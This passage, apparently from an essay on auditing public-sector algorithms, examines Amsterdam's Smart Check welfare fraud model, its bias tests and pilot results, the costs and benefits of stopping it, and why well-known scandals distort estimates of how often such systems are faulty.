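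Amsterdam first tried its welfare fraud model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compared the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
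| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It then changed how much weight each past case had in training, which removed most of the bias by nationality. In internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

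The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a 2023 pilot. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was also 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. That November, the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

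The model was biased even though anyone could inspect how each of its 15 variables affected the risk score. The city found the bias by counting mistakes in each group. In the pneumonia case, counting mistakes would have missed the asthma problem, which a graph revealed. An operator may therefore need to inspect how a model works as well as count its mistakes.

### Lost efficiency or a loss avoided

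Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. Explanations and bias tests account for only part of this total. If the forecast saving of €2.4 million a year had been real, the city would have recovered the full amount in less than three months, and stopping the project would have cost far more than the tests.

The pilot gave little reason to believe the forecast saving, which depended on the model selecting cases better than it did. The city therefore had no efficiency gain for the tests to cancel. The tests kept it from expanding a system that created more work for investigators and more trouble for applicants, though nobody has estimated what the avoided investigations would have cost.

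The case for stopping permanently is weaker. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have flagged fewer applications by raising the threshold for the risk score. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. Comparing those two figures before the pilot would have taken almost no effort and shown the city that its threshold might be too low.

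Chance may also explain part of the gender difference. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, a 22 percent higher rate for women would be 18.3 percent, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference would be about 3.6 points, so the true difference could be zero. With a lower error rate, the same relative difference would be even harder to tell from chance. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another 12 months of testing, which could have helped settle the question.

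The city went back to relying on caseworkers. Its tests had found that they, much like the model in the pilot, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. If it eventually changes how caseworkers select people, some of the money it spent on testing Smart Check will have helped improve the system that replaced it.

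Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The city stopped using the model after journalists exposed its biases. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified these biases before launch by examining the categories in the model.

### Why scandals are a poor guide to risk

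Robodebt and Rotterdam are well known because something went wrong. Audits that find nothing rarely make the news, so estimates of the risk of a serious fault based on famous cases will probably be too high.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 decision systems have serious faults, and journalists write about ten of the faulty systems and one that works well. A reader who knows only these 11 would conclude that 91 percent of systems are faulty, when the true figure is 2 percent. At a 91 percent risk, even weekly checks would seem worthwhile for the hypothetical lender. At 2 percent, the lender would gain only $9,000 from one check a year and would lose $5,000 if it ran three.

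Selection can also make the risk look too low, because undiscovered faults go unreported and operators may quietly correct mistakes that their own audits find. Those corrected mistakes would be the best evidence that audits save money, but operators have little reason to publish them.

Audits that report passes as well as failures are more informative. In its 2022 report *Algoritmes getoetst*, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of the nine government algorithms it examined met its standards and six didn't. If it had chosen the nine at random, the share of all government algorithms that fail could be from about 30 to 93 percent. Failing to meet the standards doesn't mean that a system has harmed anyone, so this share can't be used in the formula as the chance of a serious fault.

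A government could get a better estimate by choosing a few hundred systems at random from a public register, auditing all of them and publishing every result. For each fault, the auditors would need to record how many people it affected and how long it had lasted, because the value of an audit depends on the size of the loss a fault causes as well as the chance of finding the fault. Agencies would also have to list all their systems on the register, since the missing ones might be those that most need an audit.
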